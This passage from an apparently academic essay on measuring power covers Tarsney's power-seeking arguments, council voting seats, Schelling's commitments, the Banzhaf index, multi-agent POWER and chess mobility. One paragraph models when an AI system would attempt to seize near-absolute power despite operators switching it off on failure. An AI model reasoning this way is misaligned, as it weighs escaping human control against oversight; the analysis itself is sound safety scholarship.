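|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed draw | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice, first draw | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice, second draw | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the names of the bridge and the library turns the fixed draw into one of the two draws in the other seat, so the seat with a choice gives more power by relabelled inclusion. But the councillor takes each seat half the time, because the pool's chance is always 1/6 and only her preference between the bridge and the library matters. The extra draw gives the library an even higher chance, which helps only a councillor who would have taken that seat anyway.

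A larger set of options has a definite tendency to be better if it surrounds a relabelled copy of the smaller set. Suppose one seat has a fixed draw that gives the bridge an 80% chance and the library and the pool 10% each. The other seat lets the councillor make the library certain, or give it 40% and put the remaining 60% on either the bridge or the pool. Swapping the names of the bridge and the library puts the fixed draw inside the flexible seat's set. If the projects are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 in a random order, the flexible seat is better in four of the six orders. In the other two, the bridge is the councillor's favourite, and the fixed draw gives it an 80% chance, while the flexible seat can give it at most 60%.

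| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything the other offers, and more | More than 50% |
| Interiority | More in every direction | 100% |
| Relabelled inclusion | A relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and more | At least 50% |
| Relabelled interiority | More in every direction than a relabelled copy | More than 50% |

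### The veto and the sponsorship

Now add a park to the council's list, making four projects. Tarsney's negative result compares two positions like these:

- The veto seat lets the councillor rule out one project. The other three then have a chance of 1/3 each.
- The sponsor's seat lets her raise one project to 1/2. The other three then have a chance of 1/6 each.

Suppose she is content with some of the projects, which are worth 1 to her, and the rest are worth 0.

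| Projects she is content with | Veto seat | Sponsor's seat |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three | 1 | 5/6 |

A councillor who is content with any of three projects can veto the fourth and be sure of a good result. If she were the sponsor instead, the project she dislikes would still have a 1/6 chance of being chosen. A councillor who cares about only one project would rather sponsor it than have the veto.

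None of the four relations ranks these seats. The holder of the veto seat can't raise any project above 1/3, and the holder of the sponsor's seat can't lower any below 1/6, so neither seat's set of options contains the other's. Relabelling the projects doesn't change this, because each seat's options are already symmetric across the four projects.

Any complete ranking of the two seats gets the councillor's tendency wrong for some allowed goal distribution. Suppose the ranking places the veto seat higher or declares a tie. An observer could be 99% sure that the councillor is content with exactly one project, with each project equally likely to be the one, and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all possible goals. This distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, yet the councillor takes the sponsor's seat at least 99% of the time. If the ranking places the sponsor's seat higher, the same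 argument works with an observer who is 99% sure that the councillor is content with exactly three projects, because the councillor then takes the veto seat at least 99% of the time. Tarsney gives a version of this argument for any number of outcomes that is three or more.

Without information about an agent's goals, a measure of power must either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict which of them the agent will choose.

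### Why calling it a tie does not help

The two seats look evenly matched, and several reasonable measures give a tie. The possible lotteries over the four projects form a tetrahedron, and each seat gives the councillor a smaller tetrahedron with 1/27 of the full volume. The two smaller tetrahedra point in opposite directions, but the seats tie when measured by volume. Another measure, which Tarsney considers, is the highest chance the agent can give to a group of outcomes, averaged over every possible group. Both seats score about 0.65 on it. POWER also gives a tie, at 0.6, if the values of the four projects are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

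A small improvement to the veto seat shows why it and the sponsor's seat do not have equal power. Suppose that after using her veto, the councillor can also tip the draw so that one of the remaining projects has a 36% chance and the others 32% each. The improved seat gives more power than the old one because it keeps every option the old one offered and adds more. If the old veto seat and the sponsor's seat were equal, the improved seat would also give more power than the sponsor's seat. But those two seats are still unranked, because a councillor who wants only one project prefers the sponsor's seat, which gives that project a 50% chance instead of 36%.

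The same problem affects positions that offer no choice, which the no-choice axiom behind the counting rule treats as equal. Suppose one position guarantees a bridge, while another gives an equal chance of a bridge, a library or a pool. If an agent is content with two of the three projects, picked at random, it prefers the guaranteed bridge with probability 2/3. If it is content with only one, the probability is 1/3. The two positions can still have equal power in the ordinary sense, but this doesn't mean an agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

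Gallow would get an even split here because he assumes that the values are independent and spread symmetrically around their average. Under the same assumption, a random agent would also choose the veto seat and the sponsor's seat equally often. But the assumption implies that easy-to-please agents are exactly as likely as hard-to-please ones, which is a substantive claim about agents.

Ranking the seats takes only a little more information about the councillor's values, at least for these two seats. The veto seat is better for her exactly when the middle two of her four values add up to more than the highest and lowest combined. With values of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the veto seat is worth 0.73 and the sponsor's seat 0.70. If the middle values fall to 0.4, the veto seat is worth 0.60 and the sponsor's seat 0.63. An observer who knows whether middling results are closer to her best or her worst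 can therefore predict her choice without knowing which project she likes. Tarsney explains that an agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants protection against a few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to promote a few good ones.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could come close to absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can produce every possible lottery, so its options include those of every other position, and no agent that maximizes expected value can do better in any other position.

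Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. Suppose a dictator's seat lets the councillor give any one project a 97% chance, leaving 1% for each of the others. This seat doesn't contain the veto seat, since she can't reduce any project's chance to zero. A councillor who is content with any of three projects would prefer the veto seat, by 1 to 0.99. The two seats are therefore formally unranked, but no councillor could gain more than 0.01 by choosing the veto seat, while one who wants a single project would lose about 0.64.

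Tarsney's forecast therefore depends on what future AI agents will have a chance to get. If some have superhuman capabilities and a good shot at near-absolute power, most goals will make it tempting. If they instead operate among many strong rivals, as the most powerful people do now, they will mostly choose between positions that cannot be ranked by power. Knowing that power is useful for most goals would then be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

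He adds that an agent may not be tempted to seek power if its prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large. Suppose near-absolute power is worth almost 1 to an AI system, and a failed attempt is worth 0 because its operators switch it off. If the system expects 0.3 without an attempt, trying is worthwhile once its chance of success is a little over 30%. If it expects 0.95, the chance must be over 95%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how well the system can do without seizing power and whether it could succeed in seizing it.

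Thorstad thinks that most people would not want to rule the world even if they could. Tarsney's framework can partly allow for this if outcomes are described finely enough. A dictator can get a town pool built, but can't make the town freely vote for one. When outcomes are described in this much detail, nobody can have absolute power over the town, and seizing control rules out outcomes that some agents may value. Tarsney says that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. His exception is therefore strongest for agents that care about results, such as how much steel exists, and not how they come about.

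An agent might also dislike seeking power regardless of the outcome. Tarsney grants that if this aversion were strong enough, no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. That is reasonable for an agent drawn at random, but not for one trained to avoid seeking power. Its developers have some reason to think aversion more likely than attraction, even if they can't be sure the training worked.

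### When a partial ordering is enough

A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It is enough when it ranks the pair that matters, as it often does for changes to a single agent's position. If a company gives an AI agent a new password and takes nothing away, the agent can do everything it could do before and perhaps more. The company can tell that the agent's power has not fallen without knowing the agent's goals or assigning any weights. If the company swaps permission to send email for permission to run code, inclusion no longer shows whether the agent's power has fallen.

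Marta faces the same limit if she wants to insure her journey. She can use inclusion to see that losing either the car or the train would reduce her power, but not to decide which to insure if she can afford only one.

An observer who knows something about an agent's goals can rank more pairs, though not all of them, as with Kamala's films. The same test, from Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), can be used to rank the council seats. Suppose four councillors each dread a different project and are content with the other three. All four do better with the veto seat, so an observer who knew only that the councillor was one of them could rank that seat higher without using probabilities.

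When two positions cannot be ranked, an observer can still calculate the most an agent could gain or lose by choosing one over the other. Between the dictator's seat and the veto seat, the largest possible difference is 0.64 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, which would settle most practical questions. Between the veto seat and the sponsor's seat, it is 1/6 in both directions, so the calculation favors neither seat.

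A regulator that must choose which of two such agents to supervise first has to decide which kind of power worries it more. The sponsor's seat can raise the probability of any chosen outcome to 50%, compared with 33% for the veto seat, but the veto seat can reduce the probability of any outcome to zero, compared with 17% for the sponsor's seat. The sponsor's seat is more dangerous if the regulator fears that an agent will bring about a particular disaster, and the veto seat is more dangerous if it fears that an agent will block the only remedy for one.

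## Options when other agents respond

The examples of the veto seat and the sponsor's seat assumed odds that nobody else on the council could change, but real councillors would react. If they expected one member to veto the pool, they might stop proposing it, or offer her something in return for not vetoing it. When others respond to what an agent can do, gaining an option can leave the agent worse off, and agents with the same number of options can have very unequal power.

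### Winning by giving up an option

In the game of chicken, two drivers, Nadia and Oskar, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Nadia's first.

| | Oskar swerves | Oskar drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Nadia drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Oskar will drive on, Nadia should swerve, because she gets 2 instead of 1. If he will swerve, she should drive on, because she gets 4 instead of 3. He faces the same problem, so the payoffs alone don't show who will give way. If each decides by tossing a coin, they average 2.5 and crash one time in four.

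Now suppose Nadia pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Oskar can see it. He can swerve and get 2, or crash and get 1, so he swerves and she gets 4. She gets the best payoff in the game even though she has only one option left and he has two.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the general account of such moves, which he called commitments. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

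Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a used car, and the seller would accept as little as $5,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, and each knows that the other could give way. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a friend, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $5,500 for the car. Paying $6,000 would now cost him $11,000, more than the car is worth to him. A seller who understands this can take $5,500 or lose the sale. In Schelling's own example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who binds himself in this way to pay no more than $16,000.

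The bet fails if the seller doesn't know about it, and she may be able to undo it even if she does. Schelling points out that she can offer the friend a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten that otherwise she will sell at the buyer's limit and the friend will collect nothing. This is harder if the buyer has bet with many people. The tactic also fails if both sides use it. If the seller has already bound herself to accept no less than $9,000, there is no sale. When people bargain by post, their commitments can cross in the mail, and the advantage may go to whoever is known to be out of reach, because no letter can deter that person.

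Union officials can use the same tactic by stirring up their members before a wage negotiation. If the members would throw out any leader who settled for less than $2, management can see that the leaders cannot accept $1.60. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled repeatedly seeing the idea confirmed in foreign-aid and military negotiations in the early 1950s.

A defender of counting could reply that Nadia had an extra option, which was to remove the wheel. Over the whole encounter, she had more options than a driver whose wheel is bolted on, and she won by using one of them. That is a good answer for commitments people choose, but it doesn't cover a driver whose steering jams by accident before the game and who can prove it. She never had the extra option, yet she wins too. In a similar political example from Schelling, a government too weak to collect taxes may get aid that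 other countries would refuse to a stronger one.

### Options people would rather not have

A night cashier in a convenience store may not want to be able to open the safe, because that ability can attract a robber. If the robber points a gun at him, he will open the safe, and he will be right to. Velleman (1992), in *Against the right to die*, takes this example from Gerald Dworkin, whose 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* collected ways an added option can harm the person who has it.

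Other options expose people to blame. Stith (2011) considers what would happen if people could legally sell their organs. Friends might refuse a loan to a poor woman because she could have sold a kidney. She would lose their sympathy because she had the choice, even if she was wise not to sell.

Velleman's main concern is euthanasia. Ordinarily, a patient doesn't have to explain why he is alive. Once doctors offer him the option of dying, his relatives can regard his survival as his own decision and expect him to justify it. If he fears losing their respect, which may be most of what makes his life worth living, he may do best to accept, although he would have been better off without the offer. Velleman assumes throughout that patients never choose wrongly, so the harm comes from having the option, even when it isn't misused. Asking people first whether they want the option doesn't help either,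 just as a host who asks a colleague whether she would like a dinner invitation has already put her on the spot.

The natural reply is that the new option has changed the old one. Before the invitation, the colleague could stay at home without turning anybody down. Now she can either go to dinner or refuse and stay at home. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* includes the condition that adding options never worsens freedom of choice, provided that all the previous ones remain. The case is not a counterexample to this condition because, although she now has two options instead of one, her original option is gone.

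The same is true if we describe the cashier's options as lotteries. Suppose the chance of a robbery on a given night is 0.1% if cashiers can't open the safe and 2% if they can. A cashier who gains the ability to open the safe can no longer choose a shift with only a 0.1% chance of robbery.

The problem with this reply is that if every new option changed all the others, no later option set would contain an earlier one, and the condition would never apply. Whoever measures power therefore has to decide when a new option changes an existing one, which depends on how other people will react. *Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a response to Velleman, argues that a legal right to die is unlikely to make people treat staying alive as a choice that needs defending, because they are so used to taking life for granted. If that is right, most patients would keep the option of staying alive without having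 to defend it.

The cashier may be worse off, but he isn't less powerful, because he has the option to rob somebody whether or not he wants to. The same is true of the retired locksmith with his tools.

### Two options each, but unequal power

Three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Each can vote yes or no, so a rule that counts options ranks them as equals. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure in 1965. It lists every group of voters large enough to pass a proposal and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the group could not pass the proposal without that member.

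- The first and second shareholders have 99 votes together, and both are critical.
- The first and third have 51 votes, and both are critical.
- All three have 100 votes, and only the first is critical, because the proposal would still pass if either of the others left.

The first shareholder is critical three times and the others once each. Dividing each count by the total of five gives a Banzhaf index of 60% for the first shareholder and 20% for each of the others. The shareholder with 49 votes therefore has no more voting power than the one with a single vote.

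Tarsney's definition of power, as influence over probabilities, agrees with the index here. Suppose, for each shareholder in turn, that the other two vote by tossing coins. The first shareholder's "yes" gives the proposal a 75% chance of passing and her "no" gives it none. For either of the others, a "yes" gives it a 50% chance and a "no" gives it 25%. The first can therefore shift the chance by 75 percentage points and the others by 25 each, the same three-to-one ratio as in the index.

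Transferring a single vote can change the index completely, while everyone still has two options.

| Votes held | Options each | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 2 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 51, 48, 1 | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49, 49, 2 | 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The index has its own weakness because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If the third shareholder always votes with the first, the two of them decide everything and the second shareholder's 49 votes never matter, but the index would still give him 20%.

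### Counting what an agent can secure

One way to repair the count is to include only results that an agent can bring about whatever the others do. With votes of 50, 49 and 1, the first shareholder alone can defeat any proposal but can't pass one. Neither of the others can guarantee either result alone, but together they can defeat any proposal. Economists describe such abilities with an effectivity function, which specifies the sets of outcomes to which each person or group can restrict the result.

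In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, Bervoets (2009) ranks people's positions by how narrowly they can restrict the result. In his example, a person has two strategies. Depending on what the others do, one could lead to any of four outcomes and the other to any of three. Her score is the smaller number, three, and a lower score is better. This is a reasonable measure of predictability, as Bervoets intends, but not of power. A prisoner whose guards have fixed his whole day faces only one outcome, so he gets the best possible score. A measure of power would also have to count how many different results a person can secure.

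Even then, the requirement is often too strict. The shareholder with 49 votes can secure nothing alone, whether the largest shareholder has 50 votes or 51. Yet he sometimes decides the result if the largest shareholder has 50, which he never does if that shareholder has 51. Similarly, a shopkeeper can't secure a single sale, because every customer could stay away.

Commitment causes a different problem. Nadia can secure a payoff of 2 by swerving if she keeps her steering wheel, but only 1 if she removes it, because Oskar might drive on. If we measure her power by the payoff she can secure, it falls when she removes the wheel, even though removing it gets her 4.

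### POWER with several players

Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER for a single agent, at first thought that power among several agents might mean being able to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. He decided that this wasn't quite right. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, instead takes the other players' strategies as given and asks how well one player could do against them:

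POWER<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>goals</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> E(reward to player i from action a, given the others' strategies)].

As with a single agent, the outer average runs over possible goals. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project, where your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you attempt. Most real teams fall in between.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the definition works when each player's only possible goal is to win. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the two players' payoffs always add up to 1.

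| Nadia plays | Oskar plays | Nadia's POWER | Oskar's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock | At random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| At random | At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When Nadia and Oskar both always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, either could win by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 although they can't both win. If Oskar starts playing at random, Nadia can no longer exploit him and her POWER falls to 0.5. His stays at 1 because it depends only on her strategy, which hasn't changed.

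Stavrianos proves a general version of this for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Their combined POWER is at least that total, and equals it exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Any excess comes from mistakes that the other players could exploit, so POWER becomes scarcer as everyone plays better. One commenter found the theorem fairly obvious, but Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant however well people played.

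The definition can capture Nadia's gain in chicken only if the observer predicts Oskar's response. If he is set to drive on, her POWER is 2 with a steering wheel and 1 without it. If he is set to swerve, it is 4 either way. Losing an option therefore never raises her POWER while his strategy stays the same. It rises from 2 to 4 because he responds to the missing wheel by swerving. Turner mentions the torn-off steering wheel as a kind of power that the definition isn't meant to cover.

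*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) builds more of people's likely behaviour into the measure. Its metric covers a wide range of possible human goals and accounts for social norms and people's limited rationality. An AI system with a model of the world could compute the metric by working backwards from the last step. The paper cautiously concludes that raising people's power, measured this way, might be a safer objective for AI systems than maximizing a utility function directly. The metric's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts people's responses to each other and to the system.

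### Whether one agent's gain is another's loss

Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza, since each could get any toppings by asking for them. So in Tarsney's sense of power, one person's power does not necessarily reduce another's.

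Now suppose one friend stops deferring. She gains no power, because she could already get any pizza she liked, but everybody else loses the power to overrule her. If two friends want different toppings and neither will give way, they can't both have the power to get what they want. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, so an agent that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

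Whether POWER is scarce depends partly on how far the agents' goals conflict. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* puts constant-sum games at one end of a scale and games in which everyone receives the same reward at the other. POWER need not be scarce in games with a shared reward. For example, if two rescuers both want to find a lost child, each gains when the other gets a better map.

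Some distributions of power are unsafe even when agents share goals. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that when developers train AI agents to cooperate and reward them only for the task, power can become concentrated. One agent's failure or ill will could then ruin the result for all of them. For example, if only one member of a rescue team carries a radio, the whole team depends on her.

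Philosophers have had a similar dispute about freedom. Hillel Steiner holds that the total freedom of a group of people can never rise or fall, so one person can gain freedom only if someone else loses it. Carter rejects this in his interview with Costella because he thinks the total depends on how we understand property rights, how scarce things are, and how inclined people are to cooperate and to consume resources.

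Suppose two neighbours have one drill between them. If one owns it and never lends it, she can use it whenever she likes and he never can, so their chances of having it when they want it add up to 1. If they share it and each has it out 5% of the time, each finds it free 95% of the time, and the chances add up to 1.9. If each has it out half the time, the total falls back to 1.

A defender of Steiner could correctly answer that only one person can hold the drill at any moment, however the neighbours share it, but this counts only what they can do at the same time. Carter's view fits better with counting what each could do, given how the other is likely to behave. The choice between these ways of counting matters for Steiner's theory of justice, which gives everyone a right to equal freedom. If the total amount of freedom were fixed, equal shares would settle how much each person should have.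 But if the total can vary, as Carter argues, everyone could have equal freedom and still have very little, so justice also needs a principle about how much freedom people should have.

The claim that the total is fixed is much harder to defend for power than for freedom. Steiner's thesis concerns freedom from other people's interference, while power also depends on tools and knowledge. Someone who invents a better drill and publishes the design can increase what thousands of people are able to do without taking anything from anyone.

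### Bargaining power and dominance

Much of an agent's power is the ability to get other agents to do things, through either bargaining power or dominance. Bargaining power is the ability to get things from others in trade, and dominance is the ability to make them back down or obey. Someone who wins a lottery can buy a great deal but has nobody to command. Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, but it didn't get him good terms of trade. Foreign envoys offered him gifts and a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs.

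Offers and threats usually affect the other person's options differently. If a buyer offers a man $8,000 for his car, he can still keep it, and he can now also sell it. If an official threatens him with prison unless he hands it over, he can no longer keep the car and stay free. He can only give it up or go to prison. He has two options in each case, but the offer leaves him everything he could do before, while the threat removes the only option he wanted. A ruler's growing dominance is therefore much more likely than a trader's growing wealth to shrink other people's options.

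A commitment makes the distinction less clear. Before the buyer made his bet, the seller who faced the $5,500 limit could have held out for $8,000, but now she can only sell for $5,500 or keep the car. He made no threat and she still gains from the sale, but he increased his bargaining power by ruling out the higher prices she preferred.

An agent cannot use money or authority to get something that nobody else knows how to provide. Louis XV of France had wealth and obedient subjects, but he died of smallpox in 1774, when no doctor at his court could have provided a vaccine.

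## Worked example: chess

A chess player has an exact list of options on each turn, a single opponent who responds, and a known goal. The goal is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. The rules define what counts as one option, so nobody has to choose a level of description. Game records can be used to check whether the player with more options tends to win.

### Counting the moves of one piece

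Chess players judge exchanges with a rough scale on which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The number of squares a piece can move to on an empty board, averaged over all 64 starting squares, comes fairly close to this scale. *About the Values of Chess Pieces*, an article on a website about chess variants, traces this method to a 19th-century book.

On an empty board, a rook has 14 moves from every square. A bishop has between 7 and 13, depending on how near it is to the centre, and 8.75 on average. A queen can move like either, so it averages 22.75. The king averages 6.56 and the knight 5.25.

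The count puts the queen, rook and bishop in the right order and roughly the right proportion. A queen has 1.6 times as many moves as a rook, and the usual scale makes it worth 1.8 times as much. But a bishop has two thirds more moves than a knight, even though players value the two equally.

*A Better Way to Calculate Mobility*, from the same website, points out that part of the trouble is the empty board, which makes the average much too high for pieces that move more than one step. Other pieces can block a bishop, but a knight jumps over them. Suppose each square has a 30% chance of being occupied, which means about 20 pieces on the board. The fourth column below shows the averages on such a board if we also count the first occupied square in each direction, where the piece could capture an enemy or protect a friend.

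| Piece | Empty board | Scaled so that knight = 3 | 30% occupied | Scaled so that knight = 3 | Usual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 22.75 | 13 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 9 |
| Rook | 14 | 8 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 5 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| King | 6.56 | 3.75 | 6.56 | 3.75 | none |
| Knight | 5.25 | 3 | 5.25 | 3 | 3 |

On the more crowded board, each piece's count is within one point of its usual value. If half the squares are occupied, as at the start of a game, the bishop's average falls to 4.7, below the knight's. A bishop also stays on squares of one colour, so it can reach at most 32 of the 64, while a knight can eventually reach them all.

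The king is not usually given a value because losing it loses the game. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world champion Emanuel Lasker valued it at 4, while Bobby Fischer considered it infinitely valuable. Lasker's figure is close to the count's 3.75 and makes sense if the king is valued as a fighting piece. Fischer's reflects what a player stands to lose with the king, which depends on the rules for winning, not on how many squares the king can reach.

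### Legal moves and winning

Chess writers call the number of moves open to a player mobility. The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater tested how well it predicts results. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, took 380 tournament games in which neither player had won any material by move 20. He scored each group of games by subtracting Black's wins from White's and dividing by the number of games, so a score of 1 means that White won them all. The scores lay close to a straight line:

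score = 0.086 + 1.658M,

where M compares the two players' legal moves and runs from −1 to 1. Those limits fit the difference between the two numbers divided by their sum. On that reading, if White has 33 moves and Black has 27, M is 6/60, or 0.1, and White's expected score is 0.25. Being a pawn ahead at move 20 was worth almost the same to White, 0.27.

The count predicted single games much less well. Random guesses would have produced 89 error points per hundred games. (That figure fits a scale on which confusing a win with a loss counts as two points and any mistake involving a draw counts as one.) Ranking the games by mobility at move 20 reduced the errors to 63 points, and adding material reduced them to 55. No method could have got near zero, because players go on to make mistakes. Slater estimated that those mistakes accounted for 40 points in games annotated by the world champion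 Alexander Alekhine.

Newer data fit the general pattern. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, averaged 2,977 games from the 2021 world rapid and blitz championships and found that winners generally end up with more legal moves than losers. This is partly because winners have more pieces left. But in one game he describes, Black gave up a rook for a knight to open a long diagonal, gained a large lead in legal moves, and won.

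Slater thought that a computer might play tolerable chess by maximizing its lead in mobility, once it had dealt with immediate threats. In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing doubted this. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who stood better, but not that a player should aim for it. He compared this to noticing that successful men send more shirts to the laundry and concluding that sending more shirts leads to success. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of advantage. That doesn't settle the matter, because a sign can appear before an advantage without causing it.

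### A tenth of a pawn

The mathematician Claude Shannon had already given mobility a place in a formula for judging positions. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, offered an illustration that gives each side the points below and then subtracts Black's total from White's:

| What the side has | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
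| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in its pawns, of three kinds | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

The formula is a weighted sum, and the king's weight of 200 is simply a number large enough to outweigh everything else.

Each extra legal move adds 0.1, so ten of them are worth a pawn. Shannon called this a rough estimate, but Slater's figures are close to it. A pawn at move 20 shifted the score by about 0.24 on average, counting both colours. Mobility produces the same shift when M is 0.145, which is a lead of about nine moves if the players have 60 legal moves between them.

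The small weight applies only to the moves a player could make this turn, so it doesn't show that options hardly matter in chess. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, 16 with pawns and four with knights. The queen has none because White's other pieces and pawns block it. Removing the queen would raise the count to 21, since the king could then move to the queen's square. Under Shannon's formula, White would gain 0.1 for the extra move and lose 9 for the queen.

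Most of the queen's options come in later turns, and its value of 9 reflects them. A pawn one step from the far side of the board also has few options this turn, perhaps only one move, but it becomes a queen when it gets there. Material therefore partly measures options over a longer horizon, which is why the averages on a crowded board resemble the usual piece values.

### Piece values measured by machine

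Computers can now estimate piece values from results instead of experience. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) measured how well each side's pieces predicted the results of games that AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played against itself. Tang and colleagues took positions from 7,656 grandmaster games, removed one piece at a time, and measured how much this changed the evaluation by Stockfish, the leading chess program.

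| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Moves on a board 30% occupied | 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tomašev and colleagues | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The low figures for the rook and queen probably come from how Stockfish scores positions, as Tang and colleagues suggest. Since version 15.1, according to the release notes, an evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent rather than an advantage of one pawn. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is already likely to lose, so losing a queen instead can't reduce the player's chances by three times as much, even though a queen is still worth about three knights in an exchange.

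Tomašev and colleagues also had AlphaZero play under altered rules. Forbidding castling, which hardly affects how pieces move, left the pieces' values much the same, but letting pawns move more freely changed them considerably. These experiments give better evidence than a correlation does that what a piece can do affects its value.

A piece's value also varies widely between positions. In *On The Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to value a piece from its type, colour and square. Tang and colleagues rebuilt that network and compared it with one that also used the rest of the board. The second network had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for the first, on a scale where 1 is roughly a pawn. It valued a black bishop at 4.5 when White's pawns blocked its diagonal and at 9.5 when it was helping an attack from the same square.

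Programmers used to allow for some of this by refining the count. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* describes programs that count only squares where the opponent can't capture the piece. In the engine Fruit, each available move earned a knight or bishop 4 points, a rook 2 and a queen 1. A contributor to the forum thread *Most common/top evaluation features?* explains that many of a queen's moves would immediately lose it to a less valuable piece. Older versions of Stockfish also made each extra square count for less. In the copy of *evaluate.cpp* on Hugging Face, a knight's first two squares add 50 points in the middlegame and its last two add 16.

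Stockfish removed all these handwritten rules in version 16.1 and now relies on a neural network. The Stockfish project reports that it trained version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions. The evaluation code no longer has a rule that awards points for mobility, so the network has learned any weight it gives to mobility.

### Positions where the count fails

The following positions use the standard names for squares, with columns a to h from White's left and rows 1 to 8 from White's side.

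A player can have more moves available than the opponent and still be about to lose. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on a7 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White would have 25 legal moves if it were White's turn, and Black has 20. White also has a queen against Black's rook, so Shannon's formula puts White 4.5 points ahead. But it is Black's turn, and Black gives checkmate by moving the rook to e1. White's own pawns block the king's escape, and none of the queen's 17 moves would capture the rook or block the check. White needed to prevent the mate a turn earlier.

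**A sacrifice that wins.** White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White moves the queen to g8, giving check, and Black has to capture it with the rook. White's legal moves drop from 32 to 9, and the material and mobility terms of Shannon's formula go from 6.6 in White's favour to 4 in Black's. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns block every square the king could move to. White gains by giving up options, as a driver in the game of chicken can, but doesn't need to influence what Black believes, because Black's only legal reply loses.

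**Every move is bad.** White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each pawn blocks the other, and each king guards its own pawn. Both players have five legal moves, but all are king moves that leave the pawn undefended, so whoever has to move loses. Players call this zugzwang, which *6 man Chess and Zugzwangs* defines as a position where the side to move would prefer it to be the other side's turn.

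Tarsney's argument that survival gives an agent more power relied on the fact that a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing. A chess player can't, and in zugzwang that missing option would be better than any of the five available ones. Shannon showed that if players could pass, White could always get at least a draw from the starting position. If White had no winning first move, White could pass, and Black would then face the same position in mirror image, with no winning move either.

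Even a count of zero legal moves can mean either a loss or a draw. The player has lost if their king is under attack, but otherwise the position is stalemate, which is a draw.

Shannon knew that his formula would fail in the middle of an attack or an exchange. He proposed that the computer follow forcing moves until the position became quiet, and only then apply the formula. A program that looks two moves ahead finds both checkmates above without using the count.

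### One goal and many moves

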